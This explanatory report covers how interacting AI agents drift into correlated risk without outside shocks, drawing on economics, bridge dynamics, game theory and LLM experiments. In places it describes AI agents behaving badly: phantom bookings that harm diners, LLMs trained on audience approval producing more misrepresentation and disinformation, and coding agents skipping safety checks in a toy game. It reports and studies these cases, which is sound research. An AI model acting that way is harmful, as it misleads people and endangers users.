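# Correlated risk-taking among interacting AI agents without an outside shock

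## What it means for AI agents to take correlated risks without an outside shock

Correlated risk-taking occurs when many decision-makers take the same gamble, or drift into the same exposed position, at about the same time. Economists have studied it for decades among banks, traders and depositors. It now also concerns artificial intelligence because companies run large numbers of AI agents, which are programs that book, buy, trade or write code with little supervision. Most are built around a large language model. An outside event, such as bad news or a change of policy, often explains why a group of agents moves together, but sometimes they do so without one.

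*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example set in San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings because these win more confirmed seats for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the false demand. The evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people without dinner. Each reservation system performs flawlessly by its own measure, and the three could be identical. All of this could happen without any change in the number of diners or tables.

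*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced the same kind of collective movement. Populations of AI agents recommended songs from a list of 48 that no one had heard before. Each population ran on a single language model, with a different persona for each agent. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. In one "independent world", the agents learned nothing about one another's choices. In sixteen others, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had already collected in its own world, with all counts starting at zero. When the researchers split the independent world at random into two halves of 720 agents, the halves favoured nearly the same songs to nearly the same degree. The worlds with visible counts diverged from one another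 for all 13 models. The agents' choices were correlated but carried no risk, since an overrated song harms nobody.

### Agents, shocks and interaction

No sharp line separates an agent from an ordinary program, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. That paper tends to keep the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, while *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses it for anything from a heating controller to a human organisation. The choice matters little for this report, which uses "agent" for anything that selects actions based on what it observes and "population" for the set of agents whose joint behaviour is in question.

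An outside shock is a change in the agents' environment that none of them caused, such as news, a default or a new regulation. A change caused by any agent in the population is not an outside shock, even though the other agents are part of each agent's environment. For example, a trading agent that detects a sudden fall in price may have no way to tell whether the cause was an outside shock, such as a company failing, or five hundred copies of itself selling.

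Interaction means that one agent's behaviour changes another's, through rewards, observation, messages or prices. Agents can interact without conversing, as the song-recommending agents did through the running counts alone. Trivedi and colleagues formalise the effect of interaction. In the standard model of a single learning agent, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s does not depend on the agent's policy π (its rule for choosing actions). Once other agents adapt to that policy, the probability does depend on it and becomes P_π(s′|s,a). An agent that treats the old probabilities as fixed will misjudge its environment, because its own behaviour has changed them.

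An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. It can still be bad for every agent. The same agents with the same rewards may have several equilibria, and small differences in timing or scale can then determine which one the group reaches.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even identical agents act differently. This randomness isn't an outside shock, because it is present in calm periods as well as crowded ones and pushes different agents in different directions. It averaged out in the independent world, but when agents could see the counts, their interaction amplified small chance differences. Hashemi and colleagues found that, with counts displayed, the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted later popularity better than the songs' intrinsic appeal did for 12 of the 13 models. When the list also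 put the most recommended songs at the top, this held for all 13.

*Schrödinger's ants* (2020) restates a simple model of this by the economist Alan Kirman. N ants feed at two identical, inexhaustible food sources. When two ants meet, one converts the other to its own source with probability μ/N, and any ant may also switch on its own with probability ε. If ants rarely switch unprompted, most of the colony gathers at one source for long stretches and occasionally moves to the other, even though the food never changes. The colony never settles permanently, so a population can act together without reaching an equilibrium.

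### Common input, common design, interaction

Agents may act alike because they work from a common input. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes market simulations in which language-model agents replaced algorithmic traders. More such agents brought the market closer to the true value, but the benefit disappeared when the agents shared an information environment. If that information was misleading, the market could become less stable than one of uninformed traders acting at random. The reason is statistical: independent mistakes cancel as the group grows, while shared mistakes remain. (The example is not pure, since the simulated traders were also active in one market.)

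A common design has a similar effect even when the inputs differ. If a hundred lending agents in different towns all run on one model that underestimates the risk of one type of borrower, they will all make the same kind of bad loan. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve authors writing in a personal capacity, treats a shared model as an exposure that adding more agents cannot dilute. How much the errors of real language models overlap is an empirical question.

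The same monograph treats interaction separately. When each agent's behaviour depends on the rest of the fleet, total harm is no longer a simple sum of individual contributions. In a linear toy model, suppose an agent's chance of a harmful action is 2% plus half the average chance among its peers. The average m must satisfy m = 0.02 + 0.5m, which gives 4%. If agents weigh their peers at nine-tenths instead of half, the average is 20%. This multiplier raises the level of harm but does not by itself make the agents' risk-taking rise and fall together. Nagaraj and Lee argue that if agents defer to their peers more under stress, the fleet acquires a common factor without a shared shock. Their parameter values are illustrative, so the result shows that this effect is possible but not how large it is.

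Suppose each agent is isolated from the others but keeps the same model and data. Correlation from a common input or a common design would remain, but correlation from interaction would disappear, because only it requires agents to respond to one another. Statisticians would call a common input or design a common cause. A common cause need not be a shock. For example, a data feed that has been wrong in the same way all year can keep agents' behavior correlated while nothing changes.

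Real cases combine these causes. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) discusses the stock market crash of October 1987, when many funds followed "portfolio insurance", a trading rule that limits losses by selling as prices fall and buying as they rise. Formal programmes of this type covered around $100 billion, about 3% of the market's value. Between 14 and 16 October, the market fell by roughly 10%. The rules called for about $12 billion of sales over those days, but only about $4 billion had gone through, which left about $8 billion still to sell on the Monday of the crash. The funds shared a rule and responded to the same prices, and their sales moved those prices. It would be hard to say how much each of these factors contributed to the fall.

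### What "risky" can mean

An action can be risky because its results vary widely, as when an agent stakes its budget on a coin toss. If a hundred agents each toss their own coin, roughly half of them win and the total is fairly predictable. If they all bet on the same coin, they all win or all lose, even though no agent has taken a bigger gamble.

People also call an action risky when it endangers somebody else, and the phantom bookings are risky in this sense. They may let the reservation systems get tables with hardly any variation in the result, but they harm restaurants and diners.

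A group as a whole can be easy to destabilise even when each action in it looks safe. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made money by buying one asset and betting against a closely related one, expecting their prices to converge. As Danielsson and Shin recount, its success drew imitators at the major investment banks. Profit margins shrank, markets stayed calm, and the calm encouraged everyone to borrow more. Results from those years would have suggested low risk until the reversal in 1998. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* uses "systemic risk" in roughly this sense, to mean widespread instability that arises from correlated behaviour and impairs a system's normal working.

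The meanings differ most clearly when a prudent move by one agent is dangerous for the group. A trading firm that sells when its losses approach a set limit is following a sensible rule, but its sale lowers the price and pushes other firms towards their own limits. British regulators acted on this worry after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For several weeks they suspended a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market, because insurers trying to pass it might have had to sell as the market fell. Similarly, an investor who withdraws early from a fund for fear that others will do so first is being cautious, but the fund would be ruined if everybody did the same.

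Early withdrawal is what economists call a strategic complement, an action that becomes more attractive to one agent as more of the others take it. A strategic substitute becomes less attractive as more agents take it, as a shortcut does when it fills with traffic. Substitutes can protect the group by spreading agents out, but they do not do so reliably. Convergence trades became less profitable as more traders copied them, and by the spring of 1998 some funds had moved on to unfamiliar markets, but by then many traders already held the same positions and had borrowed heavily.

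When actions are complements, there are often two equilibria. In the fund, either all the investors stay or they all leave. If every investor does best when all of them stay, then staying is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives every agent more than the other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply when others are equally likely to take either action. Leaving may well be the better reply for an investor who has no idea what the rest will do. The name is misleading because "risk" here refers only to uncertainty about the other players. Suppose two firms could each release an untested trading agent, with large profits if both do it and ruin for a firm that does it alone. Holding back can then be risk-dominant and harmless, while the payoff-dominant equilibrium, in which both firms release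 their agents, endangers everyone else.

### Endogenous risk and the Millennium Bridge

Economists call this endogenous risk, which Danielsson and Shin define as the risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies within itself. It appears when individuals react to their environment and their actions also affect that environment. They argue that ordinary risk management treats the market like roulette, where bets don't affect the spin, when it is closer to poker. The later *Endogenous and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) describes risk in equilibrium as a fixed point, where the risk people perceive leads them to act in ways that produce the same level of actual risk.

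Their best-known illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames. It opened on 10 June 2000 and within moments began to sway so violently that some people clung to the rails. It then stayed shut for more than 18 months. A person walking pushes sideways with a force of about 25 newtons, alternating left and right, and completes one cycle per second, a rate at which the bridge readily swayed. If thousands of people walk independently, these pushes should cancel. In Danielsson and Shin's account, a gust of wind moves the deck and everyone adjusts their balance at the same moment, which moves the deck further. This feedback makes the crowd almost certain to walk in step, which would seem almost impossible if their steps were independent.

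The economics holds up better than the physics. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue that the sway caused people to walk in step, not the other way round. When two people take exactly opposite steps on a still deck, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck slides left under their planted feet, one person's leg comes closer to upright and pushes less, while the other's leans more and pushes harder. The net push is in the direction the deck is already moving, so on average each walker adds a little energy to the sway, whatever the others are doing.

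A bridge has natural damping c₀, the loss of energy that brings a swaying deck to rest. Each of N walkers adds an average amount σ̄ to it, and σ̄ is negative over a wide range of conditions. Total damping is c₀ + Nσ̄, which reaches zero at N = −c₀/σ̄. With more walkers than that, any movement grows exponentially. Tests by Arup, the bridge's engineers, put the critical number at 156, so by this formula each person cancelled about 0.6% of the natural damping.

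The evidence favours this account. Belykh and colleagues reviewed reports on almost 30 bridges and found few signs of walkers in step. The most definitive study found that only 20% of walkers were in time with the deck. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed in two ways at once, neither matching walking pace, which is hard to explain if synchronised steps start the swaying. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations*, an engineering survey, still attributes the swaying to walkers who locked into step with the structure.

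The corrected version is a more useful analogy for groups of AI agents, and a more worrying one. It needs no gust of wind, because past the critical number even a tiny tremor is enough. It also means that a group can become unstable while its members are still acting independently, before any correlation is visible. Someone watching only for similar behavior would have seen nothing wrong on the bridge with 150 people on it, even though the number of walkers, a property of the population itself, had already changed.

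### The question in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI"

The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the broadest survey of dangers from groups of AI agents. It describes three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that can lead to them. Correlated risk-taking falls under several of these categories, which Hammond and colleagues say overlap. The report covers shared design under the risk factor "network effects", in a passage on homogeneity and correlated failures, and it covers feedback loops and sudden shifts in group behaviour under "destabilising dynamics". It defines conflict as any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that could be improved for some without making the others worse off, so a run on a fund would count as conflict.

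The mixture of common input, common design and synchronised trading is clearest in Hammond and colleagues' footnote on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They write that instability can arise when agents all buy or sell at once because they read highly correlated signals and follow similar strategies, and that it could grow much worse if a few leading models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. They acknowledge that most research on such dynamics had used small, abstract games and simple learning programs. Darius and colleagues list herding by trading agents as a danger for electricity markets, but they worked from a constructed scenario. Experiments with whole populations of language models, like the one with the songs, are more recent.

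## When an agent is rewarded for doing better than its peers

Agents can interact through their rewards. Suppose a company runs a fleet of trading agents and scores each one on its own profit minus a fraction θ of the fleet's average profit. This fraction is the peer weight. If every agent makes $100, each scores $100 at θ = 0, $50 at θ = 0.5 and $0 at θ = 1.

An operator can create such a reward without specifying it explicitly. Basak and Makarov (2013), in *Competition among Portfolio Managers and Asset Specialization*, study fund managers whose clients send more money to whoever performs better. Let R be a manager's return divided by her rival's. If clients multiply her assets by a further factor of R^α, she acts as though her objective gave relative return a weight of α/(1 + α). This weight is 0.5 when α = 1 and 0.8 when α = 4. A company that keeps moving capital to its most profitable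 AI agents would probably create a similar incentive.

### The equilibrium, step by step

Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017), in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, solved this game for any number of fund managers. In its simplest version, each agent divides its money between cash, which earns nothing, and the same risky asset. The asset's annual return has a mean of μ and a standard deviation (volatility) of σ. Agent i holds πᵢ dollars of the asset, and the average holding is π̄. The agents' trades do not move the price.

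The agents have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the dollar amount they will put at risk does not depend on how rich they are. An agent with score z has utility −exp(−z/δ), where δ is its risk tolerance in dollars. When z follows a normal distribution, maximising expected utility comes to the same thing as maximising

mean of z − (variance of z)/(2δ).

The score is the agent's own profit minus θ times the average profit. Everyone holds the same asset, so the score moves exactly as a single holding of πᵢ − θπ̄ dollars would. Its mean is (πᵢ − θπ̄)μ and its variance is (πᵢ − θπ̄)²σ². The best value of πᵢ − θπ̄ is therefore δμ/σ², which gives

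πᵢ = δμ/σ² + θπ̄.

The first term is what the agent would hold if it had no peers. The second is a hedge: the peers' profits count against the agent, and owning more of the same asset offsets them. Holdings are strategic complements here, since each agent's best holding rises by θ dollars for every dollar on the average. If all agents are alike, then πᵢ = π̄, and solving for π̄ gives

π̄ = (δμ/σ²) × 1/(1 − θ).

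For agents that differ but invest in one shared asset, Lacker and Zariphopoulou obtain πᵢ = (δᵢ + θᵢδ̄/(1 − θ̄)) μ/σ², where the bars mark averages over the group. With identical agents, this reduces to the formula above. It does not depend on the number of agents, so two competitors amplify each other's risk-taking as much as a thousand do. They considered only strategies that stay constant over time, and among these there is exactly one equilibrium if the average peer weight is below 1 and none if it equals 1.

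For example, suppose μ is 4%, σ is 20% and δ is $10,000, so that an agent with no peers holds $10,000 of the asset. Suppose also that the asset doesn't change and no news arrives. In a fleet with θ = 0.8 whose agents all start with $10,000, each agent's best holding is $10,000 plus 0.8 × $10,000, or $18,000. Once they have all moved there, the best holding rises to $24,400, then to $29,520, and the increases shrink until the fleet settles at $50,000. With θ = 1, every round would add another $10,000 and the fleet would never settle.

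A mixed fleet takes less risk than a fully competitive one. If half the agents have θ = 0 and half have θ = 0.8, the first half stay at $10,000 and the competitive half stop at about $23,300, because the average they respond to is lower.

### Adding a private asset

With only one asset to buy, any two agents' returns are perfectly correlated at every θ, so this version cannot show whether competition changes the correlation. For that, give each agent a second, private asset with the same μ and σ, whose returns are independent of everything else. In a large group the private gains and losses cancel out of the average. They give an agent nothing to hedge, and each private holding stays at δμ/σ². The shared holding is still 1/(1 − θ) times as large, so the correlation between two agents' returns is

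ρ = 1/(1 + (1 − θ)²).

| Peer weight θ | Shared holding | Private holding | Correlation ρ | Loss if the shared asset falls 20% | The same loss as it enters the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0.50 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.80 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.8 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 0.96 | $10,000 | $2,000 |

The last column explains the behaviour. At θ = 0.8, an agent loses $10,000 when the shared asset falls, but its peers lose the same amount, so 0.8 × $10,000 is added back to its score. Risk measured by the score is the same in every row, so someone who monitored only the scores would see no change, even though the variance of an agent's actual wealth is 13 times as high in the bottom row as in the top one.

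Bielagk, Lionnet and Dos Reis (2018), in *Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns*, found the same blind spot in a richer model. Two agents with opposite exposures to a risk such as the weather can trade a stock and a contract that insures one against the other. As both care more about relative results, they trade less of the contract, since one side's gain on it is the other's loss. They trade more of the stock, and in the extreme their stock positions grow without limit and the equilibrium disappears. The agents' own risk measures do not register this. Each agent's measured risk even falls as it cares more about how it does against its rival, which would tempt both to go further.

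A 20% fall in the shared asset is an outside shock. Competition explains why the agents build up a large common position before the fall, while nothing outside is changing.

The build-up also depends on how much the agents' assets move together. In Lacker and Zariphopoulou's general model, each agent trades its own stock, whose movements are partly common to all the stocks and partly its own. For a large group of identical agents, their solution simplifies to an amplification of 1/(1 − θc), where c is the common fraction of the variance. At θ = 0.8, the amplification is 5 when the stocks are identical and about 1.7 when half the variance is common. When none is common, it is 1 at any θ, so competition doesn't lead agents in unrelated markets to take bigger positions.

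### When competition lowers risk

Constant absolute risk aversion does a lot of work in this result. The usual alternative is constant relative risk aversion, where an agent risks a fixed fraction of its wealth and compares itself with peers by ratio, not by difference. Lacker and Soret (2019), in *Many-player games of optimal consumption and investment under relative performance criteria*, give the solution for this case. With identical agents and one shared asset it simplifies to

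fraction invested = (μ/σ²) × δ/(1 + θ(δ − 1)),

where δ is now a pure number. With the same μ and σ as before, a cautious agent (δ = 0.25) invests 25% of its wealth when alone and 62.5% at θ = 0.8. A bold agent (δ = 2) does the reverse. Alone it borrows in order to invest 200% of its wealth, and at θ = 0.8 it cuts back to 111%. Nothing explodes, because at θ = 1 every agent invests the same fraction, μ/σ², whatever its own tolerance.

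The correlation can also rise or fall. If these agents also have private assets, raising θ from 0 to 0.8 increases the correlation between two cautious agents from 0.50 to 0.86 and lowers it between two bold ones to 0.24. So whether competition makes agents take the same risks depends on what kind of risk aversion they have. For AI agents, that has to be measured, and it may differ between models and between prompts.

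Basak and Makarov explain the split in a model with two managers, each trading a different stock, where the two stocks are positively correlated. When the rival invests more, the gap between the two results becomes more volatile. A manager can respond by investing more, so that her result tracks the rival's, or by investing less, which steadies her own wealth. More cautious managers, whose relative risk aversion is above 1, invest more, and bolder ones invest less. At the baseline stock correlation of 0.5 and peer weight of 0.9, their formula implies that two managers each invest 43% more than they would without competition if both have a risk aversion of 3, and 10% less if both have a risk aversion of 0.8.

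Competition can even lead agents to hold different assets. Basak and Makarov compare a case where two managers may each trade both stocks with one where each trades only her own. Two bold managers with similarly attractive stocks can both be better off specialising, because the rival's results then have fewer ways to hurt them. If two identical managers traded both stocks, they would hold the same portfolio and their returns would be perfectly correlated, whereas specialising would lower the correlation to 0.5. But specialising depends on each manager agreeing not to trade the other's stock. A manager whose own stock is much less attractive prefers that both stocks be open to both managers, and cautious managers tend to prefer this too, for the diversification.

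*Predictable Relative Forward Performance Processes* (Liang, Strub and Wang, 2023) keeps constant absolute risk aversion but lets agents trade different stocks in discrete periods. With finitely many agents, competition does not always increase risky investment, and an agent may even short a stock it expects to rise. This can happen when the stock is correlated with a rival's stock that has a negative expected return, so the rival is shorting it. With infinitely many agents and positive expected returns, competition always increases risky investment.

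### Rewards for rank

Many contests reward rank regardless of the margin, so an agent's incentives depend on whether it is ahead. Suppose two agents compete for a prize that goes to the agent with the larger final balance, and agent A leads agent B by $500 with one round to go. If neither does anything, B loses, so B gains from any gamble big enough to close the gap, even one that loses money on average.

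The same prize can lead agents to make identical bets or opposite ones, depending on who can see whose bet. Suppose A and B each stake $1,000 on red or black at the same spin of a wheel. If they choose the same colour, A stays ahead, and if they choose opposite colours, B has an even chance of winning. If only A can see the other's bet, A will copy it and be certain to win, and both will carry the same risk. If only B can see the other's bet, B will choose the opposite colour and win half the time. If neither can see the other's bet, each does best by choosing at random, and B wins a quarter of the time.

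*Strategic asset allocation in money management* (Basak and Makarov, 2014) analyses a smoother contest between two risk-averse managers who compete for clients' money. When one is well ahead, the managers' choices combine chasing the rival with doing the opposite. When they are close, they gamble in opposite directions. Some versions of the game have several equilibria, and each manager's policy depends heavily on the other's attitude to risk. A close contest between two agents may therefore lead both to take more risk while making their results diverge.

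In larger groups, it matters whether the operator rewards the best performer or penalizes the worst. Suppose 99 of 100 agents hold the same asset and the last one holds a different asset with the same spread of returns. That agent will finish either first or last, with equal probability. If only the top performer is rewarded, holding a different asset raises an agent's chance of the reward from 1% (with ties settled by lot) to 50%, so agents move away from the shared asset. If the operator instead shuts down the worst performer, holding a different asset raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 50%, so agents stay with the shared asset, which could be a hazardous one. Moving to cash is also dangerous under that rule, because an agent in cash comes last whenever the shared asset beats cash. Removing the weakest agents therefore looks like the more worrying design here, even though it resembles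 ordinary quality control.

### Relative wealth without a contest

Peers' results can matter to an agent even when no operator compares the agents. *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2008) models overlapping generations of investors who care only about their own consumption but will later compete with others of their generation for investment opportunities. If the others become richer, the competition gets harder, so each investor comes to care about relative wealth.

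Rewarding agents for relative performance can lead cautious agents to herd, as in this small example, which is not from the paper. A hundred agents start with $100 each and will later spend all their money bidding for a fixed amount of computing time, so each gets a share equal to its share of the total money. Before the auction, 99 of them enter the same gamble, which will either double or halve all their money. The agent that stays out keeps its $100 and gets about 0.5% of the computing time if the gamble succeeds, or about 2% if it fails. If it joins, it gets exactly 1% either way. Staying out yields slightly more computing time on average, but the amount is uncertain, so a sufficiently cautious agent will join.

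In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, investors herd into risky securities and drive down the securities' expected return. They know the bubble will probably burst at a substantial loss, but trading against the crowd would risk leaving them poor while everyone else is rich. Stanford's business school, in its account of the research, compared this to investors clustering around new technologies for fear of missing out (Stanford GSB, 2007). Herding in this model also moves prices, an effect that the simple model of relative reward leaves out. Marotta similarly finds that stronger incentives tilt fund managers who compete against a benchmark towards a risky asset and raise its price.

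In *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, Haruvy ran experimental markets with human participants, telling some the highest payoff in their market and others the lowest. Bubbles were larger when participants knew the highest. This fits DeMarzo and colleagues' prediction, though Haruvy's explanation is psychological. Seeing someone else's larger gain may make one's own result feel like a loss, and people who feel they are losing tend to take more risk. It is unclear whether a language model would react the same way.

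### Tests with AI agents

The closest match between theory and experiment comes from reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. In *Multi-Agent Relative Investment Games in a Jump Diffusion Market*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on a version of Lacker and Zariphopoulou's game in which prices can also jump. One network estimated how good an agent's position was and another set its holding, and the agents learned against one another's strategies. Although the networks could have made holdings depend on the date and on everyone's wealth, they converged on the constant equilibrium that Lu and colleagues had derived. Theory leaves open whether other equilibria exist, and this result is mild evidence that they don't.

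In *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave two learners less information about the market. Each learner took the difference between its own wealth and k times its rival's, and maximised the mean of that difference minus a multiple of its variance. Here k plays the same role as θ. Guo and colleagues showed that this game splits into two single-agent problems. This is because, as in the earlier derivation, the score depends only on an agent's own holding minus k times its rival's, so each learner can find the best value of that difference as if it were alone. Solving two linear equations then gives the actual holdings. Two identical learners each hold 1/(1 − k) times what they would hold without a rival.

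Both papers show that learning programs can find these equilibria, so a trained agent can reach one without reasoning like an economist. However, the objectives in both papers explicitly include relative reward and risk aversion, so the results cannot show how an agent with a less precise goal, such as a language model told to "beat the others", would behave.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come nearer to that situation. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated readers with different personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers'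 comments. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged in the text feedback variant.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
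| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The models behaved worse in nine of the ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The products, candidates and stories came from fixed datasets, so no outside shock drove the change. The risk here is harm to other people, as with the phantom restaurant bookings, rather than variable results.

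The link to competition is weaker than the title suggests. Qwen's trained sales pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.5% of the time, so it gained almost nothing from its extra misrepresentation. On social media, Llama won more often after training while spreading less disinformation. Several of the rates are also so low that a large relative increase means only a few more messages per thousand. The audience was simulated, but El and Zou ran one check with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

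Two other gaps matter more for correlated risk-taking. El and Zou did not train a comparison group on an absolute rating of each message, so the harm may come from pleasing an audience rather than from having a rival. They also trained each model against its own alternative drafts. Both models drifted in the same direction on most measures, but they did not test whether one agent's drift causes another's.

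Live trading contests compare models from several companies. In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies until 3 November 2025. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four ended with between $4,126 and $5,799. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as finding out whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. That is a question about skill, and the results don't show whether rivalry contributed to the four models' heavy losses.

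The next round, which began in late November with US stocks, was more relevant because in one of its several modes, "Situational Awareness", each model could follow its competitors' results and its own rank. Aigazine, a minor news site, reported that Grok 4.20 in this mode at one point led the whole table with a return of 34.59%, up from about 12% ten days earlier. This is weak evidence that seeing its rank made Grok take more risk. Grok also held three of the next five places in modes with different instructions, so the advantage seems to come more from the model than from the mode. The result is also one snapshot of one run in a real market full of outside news, and a high return does not by itself show how much risk a model took.

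None of these experiments is a controlled test of relative reward among language-model agents. Such a test would run copies of one model through the same simulated market many times, change only whether they see their rank or are rewarded for it, and measure the size of their positions and how correlated those positions are.

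## When an action pays more because others take it

Relative rewards are only one source of strategic complements. Many actions work better when others take them too, and two small games show how this affects a group.

In the deposit game, two agents keep money in the same fund. An agent that stays earns 4 if its partner stays and 0 if its partner leaves, while an agent that leaves earns 3 either way. If the partner stays with probability p, staying earns 4p on average, so it beats leaving only when p is above 75%.

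In the shortcut game, two coding agents share a project, and each can skip a slow safety check, which puts the project's users at some risk. An agent that skips earns 4 if its partner also skips and 1 if it skips alone, because it then has to wait for its partner. An agent that runs the check always earns 2. If the partner skips with probability q, skipping earns 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, which is more than 2 when q is above one third.

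In each game, both agents taking the same action is an equilibrium, whichever action it is. In the deposit game, staying is payoff-dominant, but leaving is risk-dominant because it earns 3 on average against a partner equally likely to stay or leave, while staying earns 2. In the shortcut game, skipping is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The payoffs don't include the users' losses.

Suppose a hundred agents play in random pairs, and each round a tenth of them reconsider and switch to whichever action does better against the current mix. If half the agents stay at the start of the deposit game, those who reconsider leave, and the share of stayers falls to 45% after one round and 9% after 16. If half the agents skip at the start of the shortcut game, the share of skippers rises to 55% after one round and 91% after 16, while the advantage of skipping grows from 0.5 to 1.7. Other starting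 shares can reverse these outcomes, even though the fund and the project are the same. With 80% staying at first, everyone ends up staying, and with 30% skipping at first, no one ends up skipping.

Two agents can learn to leave a fund together without knowing the payoffs in advance. While both still choose between staying and leaving at random, each finds that staying has earned 2 on average and leaving has earned 3. Once they begin to favour the action that has earned more, both leave.

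### Which equilibrium lasts when agents make mistakes

In the 1990s, game theorists studied what happens to such groups when agents never entirely stop making mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which the more successful action spreads but agents can switch at random in any period. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) similarly models agents who choose their best reply to incomplete information about past play but occasionally make errors. When errors are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium. In symmetric games with two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium (Yildiz, *Learning*, MIT lecture slides).

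It takes fewer simultaneous mistakes to move a group from staying in the deposit game to leaving it than to move it back. Suppose each of 20 agents chooses the better response to the previous round's mix of actions, but has a 10% chance of doing the opposite. If everyone is staying, six simultaneous mistakes bring the share of stayers below 75%, and leaving becomes the better choice in the next round. Once everyone has left, it takes 16 simultaneous mistakes to make staying the better choice again.

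| Game | Everyone currently | Mistakes needed in one round | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | stays | 6 | 89 rounds |
| Deposit | leaves | 16 | 3 trillion rounds |
| Shortcut | runs the check | 7 | 420 rounds |
| Shortcut | skips the check | 14 | 4.6 billion rounds |

So a calm, sound fund will empty after about 90 rounds and stay empty. An unlucky coincidence among the agents' own errors is enough to cause this, without any news about the fund.

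The result has serious limits. *Building Stable Conventions* and other later papers have worked out how far it extends, and *Coalitional stochastic stability* recounts two well-known objections. One, from Ellison, is that the wait can be extremely long. If the agents above err 1% of the time instead of 10%, the fund lasts about 29 million rounds on average. People might never play that many rounds, but software that plays a thousand a second would do so in about eight hours.

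The wait can also be much shorter if agents interact only with their neighbours. If the agents form a ring and each plays the shortcut game with the agents on either side, an agent with one skipping neighbour faces a 50% share of skippers. That is above the one-third threshold, so it skips too. Two adjacent agents skipping by mistake are then enough to spread skipping round the whole ring, however large it is. According to *Building Stable Conventions*, everyone taking the risk-dominant action is stable in this long-run sense on any network, if every agent is equally likely to err at any time.

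Bergin and Lipman raised a more damaging objection by showing that if the rate of mistakes depends on what the group is currently doing, some choice of rates can make any of the stable states the one that lasts. Suppose the 20 agents err 10% of the time when leaving is the norm but only 0.01% of the time when staying is. Staying then lasts about 26 quintillion rounds and leaving only 3 trillion, so the group spends nearly all its time staying, which is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Predicting what AI agents will do would therefore require data on when they make mistakes as well as how often.

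The counting argument works only to the extent that agents make errors independently, and copies of one model might make their mistakes together. If all 20 always erred at the same moment, each shared error would move the group to the other equilibrium, and the group would spend half its time in each.

### Expecting a joint rescue

The payoffs in these games were given, but among banks, the prospect of a rescue can make a risk pay more when others take it too. In *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007), if only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them. If many fail together, the regulator's best option at that point is to bail out some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to choose the same risks as the others, so that if they fail, they fail together.

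For example, suppose two banks each lend to one of two industries. Each industry collapses with a probability of 10%, independently of the other. A bank earns 10 if its industry does well. If both banks fail, a bailout leaves each bank's owners with 6. If only one fails, its owners get nothing and the other bank gains g by buying it cheaply. A bank can then expect

- 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 if both lend to the same industry
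- 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 + 0.09 × g = 9.06 + 0.09g if they lend to different ones.

The banks prefer the same industry when g is below 6, that is, when the bailout is worth more than the bargain. Choosing the same industry doesn't make either bank more likely to fail, but it raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 10%.

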